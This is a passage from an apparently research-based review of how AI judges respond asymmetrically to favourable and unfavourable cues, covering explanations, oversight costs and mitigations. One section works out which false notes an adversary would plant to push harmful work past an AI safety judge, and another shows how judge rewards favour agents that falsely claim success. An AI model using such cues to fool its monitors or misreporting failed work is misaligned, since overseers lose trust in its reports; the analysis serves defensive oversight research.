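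The paper gives detailed results for four judges on six sets of problems, which makes 24 comparisons for each appeal. Mentioning the effort behind the solution raised the average score in 23 of them, and appealing to the judge's past assessments raised it in 22. The largest increase was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19, in GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score. Combining two appeals raised Qwen2.5-14B's scores by up to 10.6%.

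Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge is vulnerable, but GPT-4o's score fell in 28 of 42 comparisons, and its average change, counting both increases and decreases, was a drop of about 0.7%. The claim that about 93% of people agreed with the solution lowered GPT-4o's score on all six sets of problems, by between 2.6% and 6.5%. Xu and colleagues found that labels reporting reviewers' approval also lowered scores.

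Pity was the least successful appeal, raising scores in only 7 of the 24 comparisons. This may be because the example in the paper admits that the solution "may have certain limitations", which a judge could treat as a sign of a bad answer.

When Qwen2.5-14B compared pairs of solutions, most appeals helped too. Adding a persuasive sentence to one solution raised its share of wins from 36% to as much as 42%. Most of the extra wins came from ties, since the other solution's share changed little.

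These results show that favourable wording can raise scores, so AI judges don't respond only to bad news. They don't show whether favourable or unfavourable wording has more effect, because the experiment included no unfavourable counterparts, such as a claim that 93% of people disagreed. It also included no neutral sentences of similar length.

### Which results contradict the asymmetry

Only experiments with both a favourable and an unfavourable cue can contradict the asymmetry directly.

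| What was measured | Result | Does it contradict the asymmetry? |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall leniency** | | |
| Computer-using agents (Sun and colleagues) | Accepted 23% of failures, rejected 7% of successes | No, a lenient judge can still overreact to bad cues |
| Factual answers (*Judging the Judges*) | Most judges guessed "correct" when wrong | No, for the same reason |
| Feedback on code (Jain and colleagues) | Most caught under 25% of invalid feedback | No, and it can justify more weight on rejections |
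| Code quality (Wahi) | Gave 4 where an expert gave 1 | No, it tested no cues |
| **Response to consequences** | | |
| Fate of the judged model (Gupta and colleagues) | Slightly more lenient on average, whatever the consequence | No, but it counts against a general pull towards harshness |
| Delays or breaches (Shahriar and colleagues) | Delays lowered detection by 25 points; breaches had almost no effect | Not for cues about the work, but strongly against a general negative pull |
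| **Response to paired cues** | | |
| Security engineer or junior developer (Shahriar and colleagues) | The engineer had more effect on four models | Yes for those models, though the labels were unequal |
| Experienced contributor or failed newcomer (Shahriar and colleagues) | The newcomer had more effect on Mistral | No, it agrees with the asymmetry |
| Explicit "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE" (Shahriar and colleagues) | "SAFE" had more effect on average for five models | Yes, but the milder wording gave the opposite result |
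| False success or failure notes on software (Brown and colleagues) | Success notes overturned a larger share of verdicts | Yes, but the share for success notes comes from few verdicts |
| **Favourable cues only** | | |
| Persuasive sentences (Hwang and colleagues) | Usually raised scores, but mostly lowered GPT-4o's | Can't tell without unfavourable counterparts |

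## Competing explanations of the asymmetry in AI judges

A good explanation of the asymmetry must also account for the cases where it disappears or reverses. Unfavourable labels had the larger effect on all seven judges that Xu and colleagues tested, and false failure notes did more damage on four of the five collections of tasks that Brown and colleagues used. But a bitter tone barely counted against an answer, and some models reacted more to "SAFE" than to "VULNERABLE".

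The asymmetry has six main candidate explanations. Two concern the source of a judge's habits, which could be the human text it learned from or later training on human preferences. The other four concern how the judge responds to a cue. It may have learned that bad reports are stronger evidence, expect good work by default, react to particular words, or defer to authority.

### Negativity absorbed from human text

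Language models learn by predicting human writing, so if people dwell on bad news, models may learn to do the same. The bias should then appear in many tasks besides evaluation, and in base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or please users.

The best support comes from experiments in which one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. Negative details tend to survive this process better than positive ones. In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield reported similar preferences in a language model that summarised such stories. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* treats results like these as a sign that the preferences exist in ordinary human culture, since models learn from what people have written.

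However, *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) reports a positivity bias in language models and suggests that it comes from the large share of positive emotion in web text. If human text can explain a bias in either direction, we can't use it to predict which one a judge will have.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested whether models react more strongly to losing money than to winning it. They asked nine ordinary models and one base model to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each amount appeared in its own prompt, eight of the nine ordinary models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, and the ninth gave mixed results. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of up to £2 about 38 points above neutral on average, but losses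 of the same size only about 10 points below. People doing the same task rate gains and losses about equally.

The base model, Llama-3.1-405B, also gave gains more weight than losses, with about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. This makes it unlikely that later training hid a negativity bias learned from text. When Marks and Vollberg had models choose between gambles and guaranteed amounts, losses counted between 0.9 and 1.6 times as much as gains, compared with about twice as much for people. A general negativity bias should have affected both feelings about money and verdicts on code, though the two are very different.

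An older model also learned more from good news. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3 choose repeatedly between slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. They described its choices with a standard learning rule:

new value = old value + learning rate × (payout − old value)

The best-fitting learning rate was 0.87 after better-than-expected payouts and 0.10 after worse ones. At these rates, a machine's estimated value would rise from 25 cents to about 47 after a win but fall only to about 22 after a loss. A model that simply tended to stay with the same machine might produce similar figures, because it would seem to ignore its losses.

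When Claude saw what the machine it had not chosen would have paid, it learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones. This asymmetry disappeared when the prompt said that someone else was playing. So Claude learned more from results that supported its own choice, whether those results were good or bad.

### Bad reports as stronger evidence

A judge may react more to complaints because it has learned that they are more informative than praise. Most code passes routine checks, and many reviewers praise freely but complain only when they find a problem. A model could learn these patterns without giving bad news extra weight for being bad. It should then respond most to the more distinctive cue, even when that cue is favourable, as several models did with Shahriar and colleagues' labels for the code's author.

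Failure notes should also overturn more verdicts than success notes, even if the judge considers both equally reliable, because one fault is enough to make a run fail, while success requires meeting every requirement. A judge that approves a run has usually just found no fault, so it may have missed one. But a judge that rejects a run can often point to the fault, which contradicts a note saying that the run met every requirement. This may be why failure notes did the least damage on SWE-bench Verified, where passing tests are direct evidence of success.

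Diagnosticity is a weaker explanation for judges that had already checked the work, such as the Claude judges that reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Learned diagnosticity might explain why judges take failure notes more seriously in general, but not why they give failure notes so much weight when their own evidence is better.

A judge that treated earlier verdicts as evidence about the next item should keep learning as they accumulate, but in Temkit's experiment on conversation history, 50 verdicts had about the same effect as five. Temkit concludes that gradual Bayesian updating doesn't fit this result. That conclusion may be too strong, because five verdicts might already teach a judge most of what it can learn about the expected standard.

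### The missing test of ability against morality

When people judge someone's honesty, a theft outweighs honest acts, but when they judge ability, a brilliant performance outweighs poor ones. If AI judges have learned the same beliefs about how diagnostic each kind of behaviour is, favourable cues about ability should also affect them more than unfavourable ones. This would be hard to explain with a general negativity bias.

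No published experiment appears to have tested this on language models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) comes close, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o rated the same person for both immorality and incompetence. But it doesn't compare good acts with bad ones, and Claude's ratings in one scenario were 6.99 and 6.89, too near the apparent maximum of 7 to show much difference between the two. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) examines models' impressions of competence and lists the words associated with high and low competence, but it doesn't measure how much a success or a failure changes those impressions.

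Experiments that label the work don't settle the question either. The "Project Zero engineer" label had more effect than the "junior developer" label on four models, which fits the human pattern, but "GPT-2" lowered scores more than "GPT-4" raised them. Neither pair of labels was matched for strength.

A test could separate diagnosticity from negativity bias by describing an agent's record to an AI judge. For ability, the record might include solving a problem that most agents fail or failing one that most agents solve. For honesty, it might include reporting a hidden fault in the agent's own work or altering a test to conceal one. The experimenter would first ask the judge how often capable and incapable agents, or honest and dishonest ones, do each of these things. If diagnosticity explains the asymmetry, the success should affect the judge's assessment more than the failure, and the concealment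 more than the admission. If the failure had more effect than the judge's own estimates justified, that would be evidence of a negativity bias.

The test would have to ask AI judges to rate an agent's ability rather than one piece of its work. An excellent proof shows that its author is skilled even if the author makes a mistake in another proof, but a mistake in the same proof would make it wrong. In most experiments, AI judges rate a single answer or run, where a fault can count heavily even if successes are better evidence of ability.

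### A default expectation of good work

Xu and colleagues suggest that judges behave as if anchored near a default score, and deduct points for bad cues much more readily than they add them for good ones. This may be because judges treat competent work as the default, so praise gives them little new information compared with criticism.

If so, judges that expect poor work should respond more to praise. But favourable labels had almost no average effect on GPT-4.1, even under the very strict instruction. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because an instruction to mark strictly doesn't imply that most of the answers are poor.

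Two other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that praise only repeats what the judge already assumes. If it did, reported approval from reviewers should have left Llama-3.1-8B's scores unchanged, but it lowered them. Brown and colleagues also gave success notes only to judges that had already rejected the run. The claim of success was new information to those judges, yet on most tasks it overturned fewer verdicts than the claim of failure did.

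Researchers could directly test whether the asymmetry comes from a judge's default expectation about how much work is good by telling the judge that 10%, 50% or 90% of a batch is good and attaching the same cues each time. The default should have less influence once the judge has a figure to use instead.

### Caution from training on human preferences

After learning to predict text, most models are trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people object more to a harmful mistake than to excessive caution, judges may learn that condemning work is safer than approving it. Temkit proposes caution learned in training as one of several causes, citing evidence from Cheung and colleagues that fine-tuning produces the bias towards answering "no"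 in moral dilemmas.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs, words about violence and some names for minority groups. Christian and colleagues attribute this to training against harmful replies. Another model from the same developer gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code.

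Christian and colleagues then compared the scores with standard ratings of how positive or negative each word is. In eight of the ten models, scores changed more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal. The researchers suspect that asking human raters which reply is better, and never which is worse, makes reward models less sensitive to differences at the negative end.

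This shows that preference training needn't make a model especially sensitive to bad things, and that the wording of the question matters. A judge asked how good some work is may weigh evidence differently from one asked how bad it is. Trained caution remains a possible explanation, because a reward model could penalize every bad word heavily and still distinguish poorly between them.

Other results suggest that caution explains at most part of the asymmetry. Models searching for security flaws reacted far more to a reminder about delays than to a warning about breaches. Huang found that in moral dilemmas, several of the newest models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, tended to affirm whatever the question proposed. A proper test of the explanation would compare the same model before and after preference training, using matched good and bad cues. Neither Xu and colleagues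 nor Brown and colleagues made this comparison.

### Preference for particular words

A tendency to answer "no" could make a judge look harsh, but it can't explain the results of Xu and colleagues, whose judges answered with a number. It also fits poorly with the results of Brown and colleagues, whose judge became harsher whether or not the bad verdict was "no".

A model can also answer "no" because it doesn't know. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to do this when they lack the knowledge to answer a yes/no question. Relevant context and an "I don't know" option generally reduced this tendency, while step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it. A note that made a judge less certain might therefore produce a "no" without persuading the judge that the work was bad. This can't be a general rule for judges,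 though, because Sun and colleagues' judges of computer-using agents mostly erred by approving tasks that the agent hadn't finished.

Judges might also react to negative words in what they read. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) asked six recent models to mark passages in 50 news articles that could trigger a cognitive bias in readers. A passage counted as triggering negativity bias only if it gave bad information disproportionate weight, so negative wording alone wasn't enough. Given ten annotated articles as examples, the models marked negativity bias in 39 articles on average, compared with 23 in the final human labels.

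Many of the models' mistakes were associated with negative words. Of the passages that models marked for negativity bias but in which annotators had found no bias of any kind, 59% contained a negative word, compared with 20% of random passages of the same length. In one article with no bias triggers, all six models marked a plain report of a death toll as biased.

Part of the difference may come from the instructions, because the models received a one-line definition of each bias while the annotators had a detailed codebook. The annotators disagreed at first, with one marking negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11. The models also marked too many appeals to authority (30 articles against 19), again often because of an obvious word such as "expert". So the models seem to rely on conspicuous words in general, not just negative ones.

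Detecting a negative word is also different from lowering a score because of it. Xu and colleagues' bitter rewrites were full of negative words but barely lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores, while a short note about reviewers' disapproval lowered them more than any other label. The judge was responding to the note's claim rather than the number of negative words.

### Deference to authority

Judges may defer to whoever seems to know best. That would explain why Brown and colleagues found that confident notes from experts had the most effect, and why judges abandon conclusions they have just confirmed. Brown and colleagues compare this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, which increased with model size in earlier research. The two Claude judges deferred most often, but the experiment had only four judges, so the cause could be something particular to Claude. In the 2023 experiments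 on external information, ChatGPT showed a clearer authority bias than two smaller models, Vicuna and Alpaca. Size may not be the reason, because the models also differed in training.

Models don't always rank people above machines. In a 2025 prediction experiment, an agent built on a language model gave less weight to human advice than to an algorithm's, and penalised human errors more heavily despite similar error rates. Perhaps models give more weight to algorithms for numerical predictions and to experts for reviews of finished work. If so, the same bad signal can have a different effect depending on whether it concerns a person or an algorithm.

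Deference alone doesn't explain why judges give in more often to an expert's note reporting failure than to one reporting success. The expert has the same authority in both cases, so the two notes should be equally persuasive.

### Similar behaviour doesn't show a shared mechanism

Even if AI judges and people showed the same asymmetry, the causes could differ. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that models make some of the same logical errors as people, such as letting a statement's believability affect whether they judge an argument valid. Models can pick up these errors just by learning to imitate human text, without any mechanism designed to resemble human thought. They might copy the errors directly or learn a shortcut that usually helps them predict what comes next.

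Schubert and colleagues show that the asymmetry can arise without imitation or emotion. They used reinforcement learning to train simple agents specifically for choice tasks like the slot machine tasks. Like people, these agents also learned more from good results than bad ones for the options they chose, more from bad results than good ones for the options they hadn't chosen, and equally from both when they had no control over the choice. The agents had learned to collect as much reward as possible, so the asymmetry may be a useful strategy for such tasks rather than a flaw inherited from people.

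A bias in AI judges may also resemble a human one but have a different cause. Christian and colleagues found that reward models often gave higher scores to more common words, even after accounting for how positive the words were. They compare this to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have seen often. But a reward model starts out as a model trained to predict text, which gives common words a high probability, and some of that preference may simply remain in its scores.

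The results of the money experiment depended on the format of the question. When GPT-5 nano rated gains and losses in separate prompts, it rated gains more intensely. When it rated them together in one prompt, the difference disappeared, and Kimi K2.5 began to rate losses slightly more intensely. A stable attitude towards good and bad shouldn't change this easily. Steering a judge's hidden states doesn't identify the mechanism either, since it shows only that changing those states in a certain way can alter the score.

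### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Diagnosticity and a default expectation of good work are two parts of the same calculation, because Bayes' rule combines the strength of a cue with the judge's prior beliefs. Human text and preference training could both have taught judges those beliefs. A preference for the word "no" could add to the effect in yes/no verdicts, but not in numerical scores.

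The most plausible explanation for the effect of the false notes combines deference with a difference in evidence. Deference explains why a judge gives up a verdict it has checked. The asymmetry could arise because a judge can often point to a fault but can rarely prove that there are none. An experiment could test this with success notes that dispute the specific fault the judge found, and failure notes that name a specific requirement the judge has confirmed. If the difference in evidence causes the asymmetry, the asymmetry should shrink, because both notes would contradict something the judge had seen.

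No single explanation covers all seven kinds of label attached to answers. Reported approval lowered the score, which suggests that the judge distrusted some of the praise, while the claim of careful revision raised the score. A general negativity bias could add a little to the penalties, but the results on tone, money and reassuring security verdicts make it unlikely to be the main cause.

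## What the asymmetry does to oversight, and which cues an adversary would choose

Flip rates measure how often a false note overturns a correct verdict. The number of errors also depends on how much of the work is good, and the harm depends on how serious each kind of error is.

### From flip rates to costs

Suppose an agentic judge reviews 800 good runs and 200 bad ones, and that without notes it would judge them all correctly. Each run then arrives with a misleading note from a confident expert. If the notes have the effect that Brown and colleagues measured on file-management tasks, they overturn 50% of the correct approvals and 18% of the correct rejections:

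false alarms = 800 × 0.50 = 400

misses = 200 × 0.18 = 36

The judge makes 11 times as many false alarms as misses. The asymmetry explains only part of this. There are four times as many good runs as bad ones, so equal flip rates would still have produced four times as many false alarms as misses.

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the 36 misses still do more harm than the 400 false alarms, since they are equivalent to 720 false alarms. The two totals would be equal if a miss did about 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. This break-even point depends heavily on how common bad work is.

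| Bad runs per 1,000 | False alarms | Misses | Break-even cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 475 | 9 | 53 |
| 100 | 450 | 18 | 25 |
| 200 | 400 | 36 | 11 |
| 500 | 250 | 90 | 2.8 |
| 800 | 100 | 144 | 0.7 |

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, misses do more total harm than false alarms when 200 of 1,000 runs are bad, but less when 100 are. The balance also depends on the flip rates. On the software tasks, success notes had the higher rate (36%, against 21% for failure notes). At those rates, 800 good runs and 200 bad ones would give 168 false alarms and 72 misses, and the total harm from each would be equal if a miss were only 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm.

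When misses do much more harm than false alarms, the asymmetry can reduce the total harm. A judge that gave in to both kinds of note 34% of the time, the average of 50% and 18%, would make 272 false alarms and 68 misses. If a miss does 20 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, its errors would do 1,632 units of harm, compared with 1,120 for the asymmetric judge. The asymmetric judge does better whenever a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm.

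These figures assume a perfect judge and a misleading note on every run, which is close to the worst case. Real reviewers are usually right, and their mistakes may lean toward praise or blame. If they wrongly condemned 5% of the good runs and wrongly praised 20% of the bad ones, the same flip rates would give 20 false alarms and about 7 misses. Misses would then do more total harm if each were more than about 3 times as bad as a false alarm, down from 11 times. So when reviewers wrongly praise more often than they wrongly condemn, misses can be the bigger problem even if the judge reacts more to blame.

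Notes can also correct wrong verdicts. Brown and colleagues' notes contradicted every first verdict, so they were right whenever the judge had been wrong. With both corrections and new errors counted, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 62.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 70.5% to 62.8% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 72.1% to 67.8% for Qwen3-235B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no net change. But notes of this kind are right only 24% to 30% of the time, and a reviewer that inaccurate would soon be replaced.

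The calculation also counts each error separately, although false alarms can cause misses. In the original example, the judge rejects 564 runs, of which only 164 (29%) are bad. Suppose people have time to check 200 rejections, which would have been enough to check them all before the notes arrived. If they pick at random, they will find about 58 of the bad runs and leave 106 unchecked. Releasing the unchecked runs raises the number of misses from 36 to 142, while blocking them holds up about 258 good runs. Either way, reviewers find that most rejections are mistaken and may stop taking them seriously, as OpenAI feared its engineers would.

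### When a second judge sees the first verdict

In many pipelines, more than one judge reviews the work, and people trust a rejection more when two judges agree on it. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the second judge reached its verdict independently.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs are bad. A first screen flags 90% of the bad runs and 10% of the good ones, and a second judge, working alone, rejects 95% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones. If their errors are independent, 171 bad runs and 4 good ones will be both flagged and rejected, so a run that fails both checks is 98% likely to be bad. Now suppose the second judge sees the flags, and this makes it reject half of the flagged good runs it would otherwise have approved. It will then reject 42 of the 80 good runs that the screen flagged. Even if it also rejects all 180 flagged bad runs, a run that fails both checks is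 only 81% likely to be bad.

The flag alone has a likelihood ratio of 9. An independent second rejection would raise that to 171, but a rejection by a judge that has seen the flag raises it only to about 17. The 50% flip rate is probably too high, because judges gave less weight to a note credited to an earlier AI judge than to one from an expert. At 25%, both judges would still reject 23 good runs, compared with 4 if they judged independently.

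Kapetanovic and colleagues measured something close to this on 222 messages that an earlier classifier had mislabeled. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them when it didn't see the earlier label and 25 when it did. It corrected 51 when the prompt called the message a revision but didn't give the label, so the revision wording alone can't explain the drop.

In the same data, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong label to 146 of the 222 messages without seeing it. Seeing the label raised that number by about a quarter, to 181. The two models therefore had little independence to begin with, and most of the repeated mistakes came from both misreading the same messages. The wrong labels could be too harsh or too mild, so the experiment doesn't show whether mistaken rejections persist more than mistaken approvals. Brown and colleagues' flip rates suggest that they would, but that is an inference from notes credited to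 an expert.

How work moves through a pipeline may matter as much as the judge's own asymmetry. If only rejected work goes on to another judge, with its earlier score attached, later judges mostly see bad verdicts. They can correct false alarms but not misses, which never reach them, and seeing the earlier score makes them less likely to correct a false alarm.

A single judge can also carry a mistake from one verdict to the next. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI meta-reviewer, a model that judged other reviewers' comments on scientific papers, several in one conversation. Once it had decided that a reviewer was discussing the wrong paper, it applied nearly identical reasoning to everything else from that reviewer. On another paper, it rated three similar concerns as significant with almost the same explanation each time, so a tally of its verdicts would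 count one finding three times. Human experts consistently rated those concerns as marginal.

Hiding the earlier verdicts doesn't make judges independent either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation between errors)

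For ten open-weight judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Better judges shared more of their mistakes. Three frontier models from different companies were each right on 91% to 93% of comparisons, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.6% of items. At 7.7 times that rate, both will be wrong on about 5%.

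In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

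Neither experiment separated unanimous approvals from unanimous rejections. Showing every member of a panel the same unfavourable note should produce more false agreement on rejection than on approval, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### What a model learns from its judge

When a judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, an error can persist beyond the item that caused it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which errors persist. They trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

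In one case, Yue and Vance used a strict judge that accepted only answers it considered more than 98% likely to be correct. Among the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B got 12 of these right, but the judge rejected 11 of the 12. When tested on new questions after training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former states whose capitals it had known. It still answered questions about present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had declined to answer about.

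The judge was only slightly uncertain about these answers. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, just below the threshold. Training turned this small difference in confidence into a rule about a whole category.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another set of verdicts from a judge, changed only the 12 about former states, and trained new models. Llama refused 5% of the capitals it could name when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. The loss of a category didn't show up in accuracy or the overall rate of "I don't know". A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss, because the judges doubted the same answers.

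Wrongly accepted answers carried over to new questions much less. Judges rewarded their own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. The student had memorised each rewarded mistake for the specific question it answered.

The comparison isn't evidence that only harshness spreads through training, because the mistaken rejections fell on a recognisable kind of question, while most of the mistaken acceptances were scattered. Rewards also spread when they followed something the model could recognise. In all eight runs, models trained by judges that rewarded long answers gave long answers to new questions. General leniency had a lasting effect too. A model trained by a lenient judge never learned to hold back and gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for a model trained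 with the answer key.

The judge's errors seem to matter when they follow a visible pattern, which unfavourable cues could create. If a first screen raises false flags mostly on one type of task, and the flags lower the rewards, the model may learn to avoid that type. Yue and Vance's results make this plausible, but they studied short factual answers and didn't test notes or labels. When they tried a different task, involving refusals, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories.

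Hesitation is also a visible pattern, and several judges marked it down. A harsh judge can make a model too reserved or make it bluff, depending on the reward for admitting doubt. In Yue and Vance's experiment, "I don't know" always earned 0.5, so a harsh judge made the model withhold answers it knew. If it had earned 0.1, the model would have gained by answering whenever its answer had more than a 10% chance of being accepted.

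Admitted failures create a similar problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared failed agents that admitted failure with failed agents that claimed success. Judges rated the honest runs as more like failures. Removing explicit admissions from the record didn't eliminate the effect, apparently because judges also took long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign that the work was complete.

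The incentive to claim success falsely is hard to avoid because a judge is right to treat an admission of failure as strong evidence of failure. The judges of computer-using agents accepted 23% of failed runs on average. Suppose a judge accepts 23% of the failed runs in which the agent claims success and none of those in which it admits failure. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a false claim of success gets an average reward of 0.23 and an admission gets 0. Training would favour the false claim even though the judge weighed the admission correctly.

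Models might also stop admitting failure even without such a penalty. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) examined training in which the reward depended on the outcome of the task and not on how the model reported it, and found that models' disclosure of their failures was unstable. This makes it harder to attribute a decline in honesty to the judge, since training can change disclosure even when the reward does not target it.

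Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge whose ratings depend on other agents' opinions may pass that dependence to the model it trains. Their experiment included no training, so this too is an inference.

### Unfair praise and unfair blame

The misleading notes so far have been honest mistakes, but someone with an interest in the verdict would choose the direction of the cue deliberately. *Immunizing Online Reputation Reporting Systems* (Chrysanthos Dellarocas, 2000) describes how a seller in an online marketplace can collude with buyers to give itself unfairly high ratings ("ballot stuffing") or a competitor unfairly low ones ("bad-mouthing").

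Even in a simple average, adding a good rating and adding a bad one can have effects of different sizes. If a seller has 100 ratings averaging 4.8 out of 5, another 5 raises the average by 0.002 and a 1 lowers it by 0.038. For a seller with an average of 1.5, the extra 5 has the larger effect. This is the headroom problem again, and it arises without any negativity bias. An AI judge can add its own asymmetry, and a single note about one run isn't diluted by 100 other ratings.

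For someone who simply wants to cause as many errors as possible, unfavourable cues are the obvious choice. With 80% good runs and the flip rates from the first example, a failure note on a randomly chosen run produces an error 40% of the time, and a success note 3.6% of the time. Most adversaries want a particular result, though, and have to consider what it is worth:

expected gain = chance that the cue changes the verdict × value of the changed verdict − expected cost of being caught

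At flip rates of 50% for false complaints about good work and 18% for false praise of bad work, a complaint is 2.8 times as likely to succeed. If the risks are equal, an adversary would still gain more from praise when winning approval for its own work is worth more than 2.8 times as much as having a rival's work rejected.

An adversary will often gain more from a favourable cue about its own bid than from an unfavourable cue about a rival's, because removing one rival helps only a little when there are many. Suppose a contract worth 100 goes to one of the approved bids, chosen at random, and a firm with a bad bid faces ten approved rivals. Approval would give the firm a 1 in 11 chance of the contract, worth about 9.1, so a favourable cue with an 18% chance of working is worth about 1.6. If the firm's bid were already approved, removing one rival would raise its chance from 1 in 11 to 1 in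 10, worth about 0.9, so an unfavourable cue with a 50% chance of working is worth about 0.45. With only one rival, the favourable cue is worth 9 and the unfavourable one 25. At these flip rates, the unfavourable cue is worth more against one or two rivals, and the favourable cue is worth more against three or more.

Some approvals are worth far more to an adversary than any rejection. A party trying to get a harmful change past a safety check may need only one miss, so an 18% chance of success would be attractive. If it can submit work many times, the judge's relative resistance to praise gives little protection. The asymmetry makes favourable cues less effective, but the value of an approval can easily outweigh that.

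The same party can gain indirectly from unfavourable cues. When people have time to check only some of the rejections, false alarms about other work use up that time and make them less likely to find a real fault. The party can gain this way even if no rival loses, but false alarms help a harmful change through only if unchecked work goes ahead.

An adversary probably runs less risk of being caught with false praise than with false complaints. Someone whose good work has been condemned has a reason to appeal, which may expose the false complaint, but nobody has a similar reason to challenge an undeserved approval. Dellarocas also noted that hiding sellers' identities makes bad-mouthing harder but does less against ballot stuffing, because a seller can still reveal itself to its accomplices.

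Adversaries who plant false cues also make honest cues weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a reviewer flagged 60% of bad work and 5% of good work, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of 12. If rivals add false flags to a tenth of the remaining good work, 14.5% of good work will carry a flag and the ratio will fall to about 4. A judge that still uses a ratio of 12 will condemn too much work.

Praise can stop being evidence of good work. Suppose honest reviewers praise 40% of good work and 10% of bad work, so praise has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of good work. If the owners of bad work then arrange praise for half of the bad work that honest reviewers didn't praise, 55% of bad work will have praise, and praise will become slight evidence that work is bad. A judge that lowers its score after reading that reviewers approved, as Llama-3.1-8B did, might have learned something like this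 from advertisements and fake reviews. But if it discounts praise and still trusts complaints, it is protected against self-promoters but not against rivals who arrange false complaints.

These calculations use flip rates from deliberately plain notes that researchers wrote to study how judges behave. People trying to deceive a judge would adapt to it, and their success rates in the two directions could be quite different.

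## Ways to reduce the effect, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to leave notes out of the prompt so that they can't sway the judge. But some notes are right, and each of the four remedies that Brown and colleagues tried against misleading notes also blocked some useful corrections. A developer therefore has to know how often the notes are useful.

### Judging without the cue

Clinical trials face a similar problem, so researchers often don't tell the clinicians who assess patients which treatment each patient received. Guerra and colleagues apply this idea to AI judges. In blind judging, the judge gets only the question and the answer, while informed judging adds what others have said.

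Blind judging helps when the hidden information is wrong. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 corrected only about half as many mislabelled messages when it could see the earlier label. But hiding cues doesn't fix a judge that is unreliable for other reasons. Guerra and colleagues' four open-weight judges agreed only weakly even when blind (0.235 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

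Some outside information, such as a correct reference answer, is also worth giving the judge. The same four judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong answers 2.32. When the prompt included the benchmark's correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap doubled. A correct reference answer shifts verdicts at least as much as a reviewer's note does, but the judge can check the work against it, which it can't do with a note like "An expert found that this run failed."

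One way to reduce the effect may be to pass on what a reviewer found but leave out the reviewer's verdict. If the note says "Row 117 has the wrong date", the judge can check that row. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, a note asking the judge to check for errors also had about a third of the effect of a note stating that there were errors.

Guerra and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the judge rates the work blind first, then sees the context and reports whether its rating changes. This requires a second run, which should be in a new conversation so that the first verdict doesn't influence the second. When the two verdicts differ, someone still has to decide which to believe, but they know that the context caused the difference.

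Cues inside the answer are harder to hide. Xu and colleagues had a language model rewrite labelled answers to neutralise the label, but this removed only 9% to 15% of the shift in scores. This is odd because two of the three labels were separate notes that could have been deleted. The researchers chose rewriting because a deployed system can't identify which part of its input is a cue. That is true of text from strangers, but a pipeline that adds its own labels can remove them.

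### A fresh conversation for every item

A judge's earlier verdicts are easy to withhold by starting a new conversation for each item. Temkit recommends this where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. It completely removes the influence of history, but loses the savings from processing many items together.

Judging each item in a new conversation may also remove useful guidance, if earlier verdicts show the judge what standard to apply. A developer could keep that guidance by opening every conversation with the same few worked examples, good and bad. The judge would then apply the same standard to every item, though the choice of examples can bias the verdicts.

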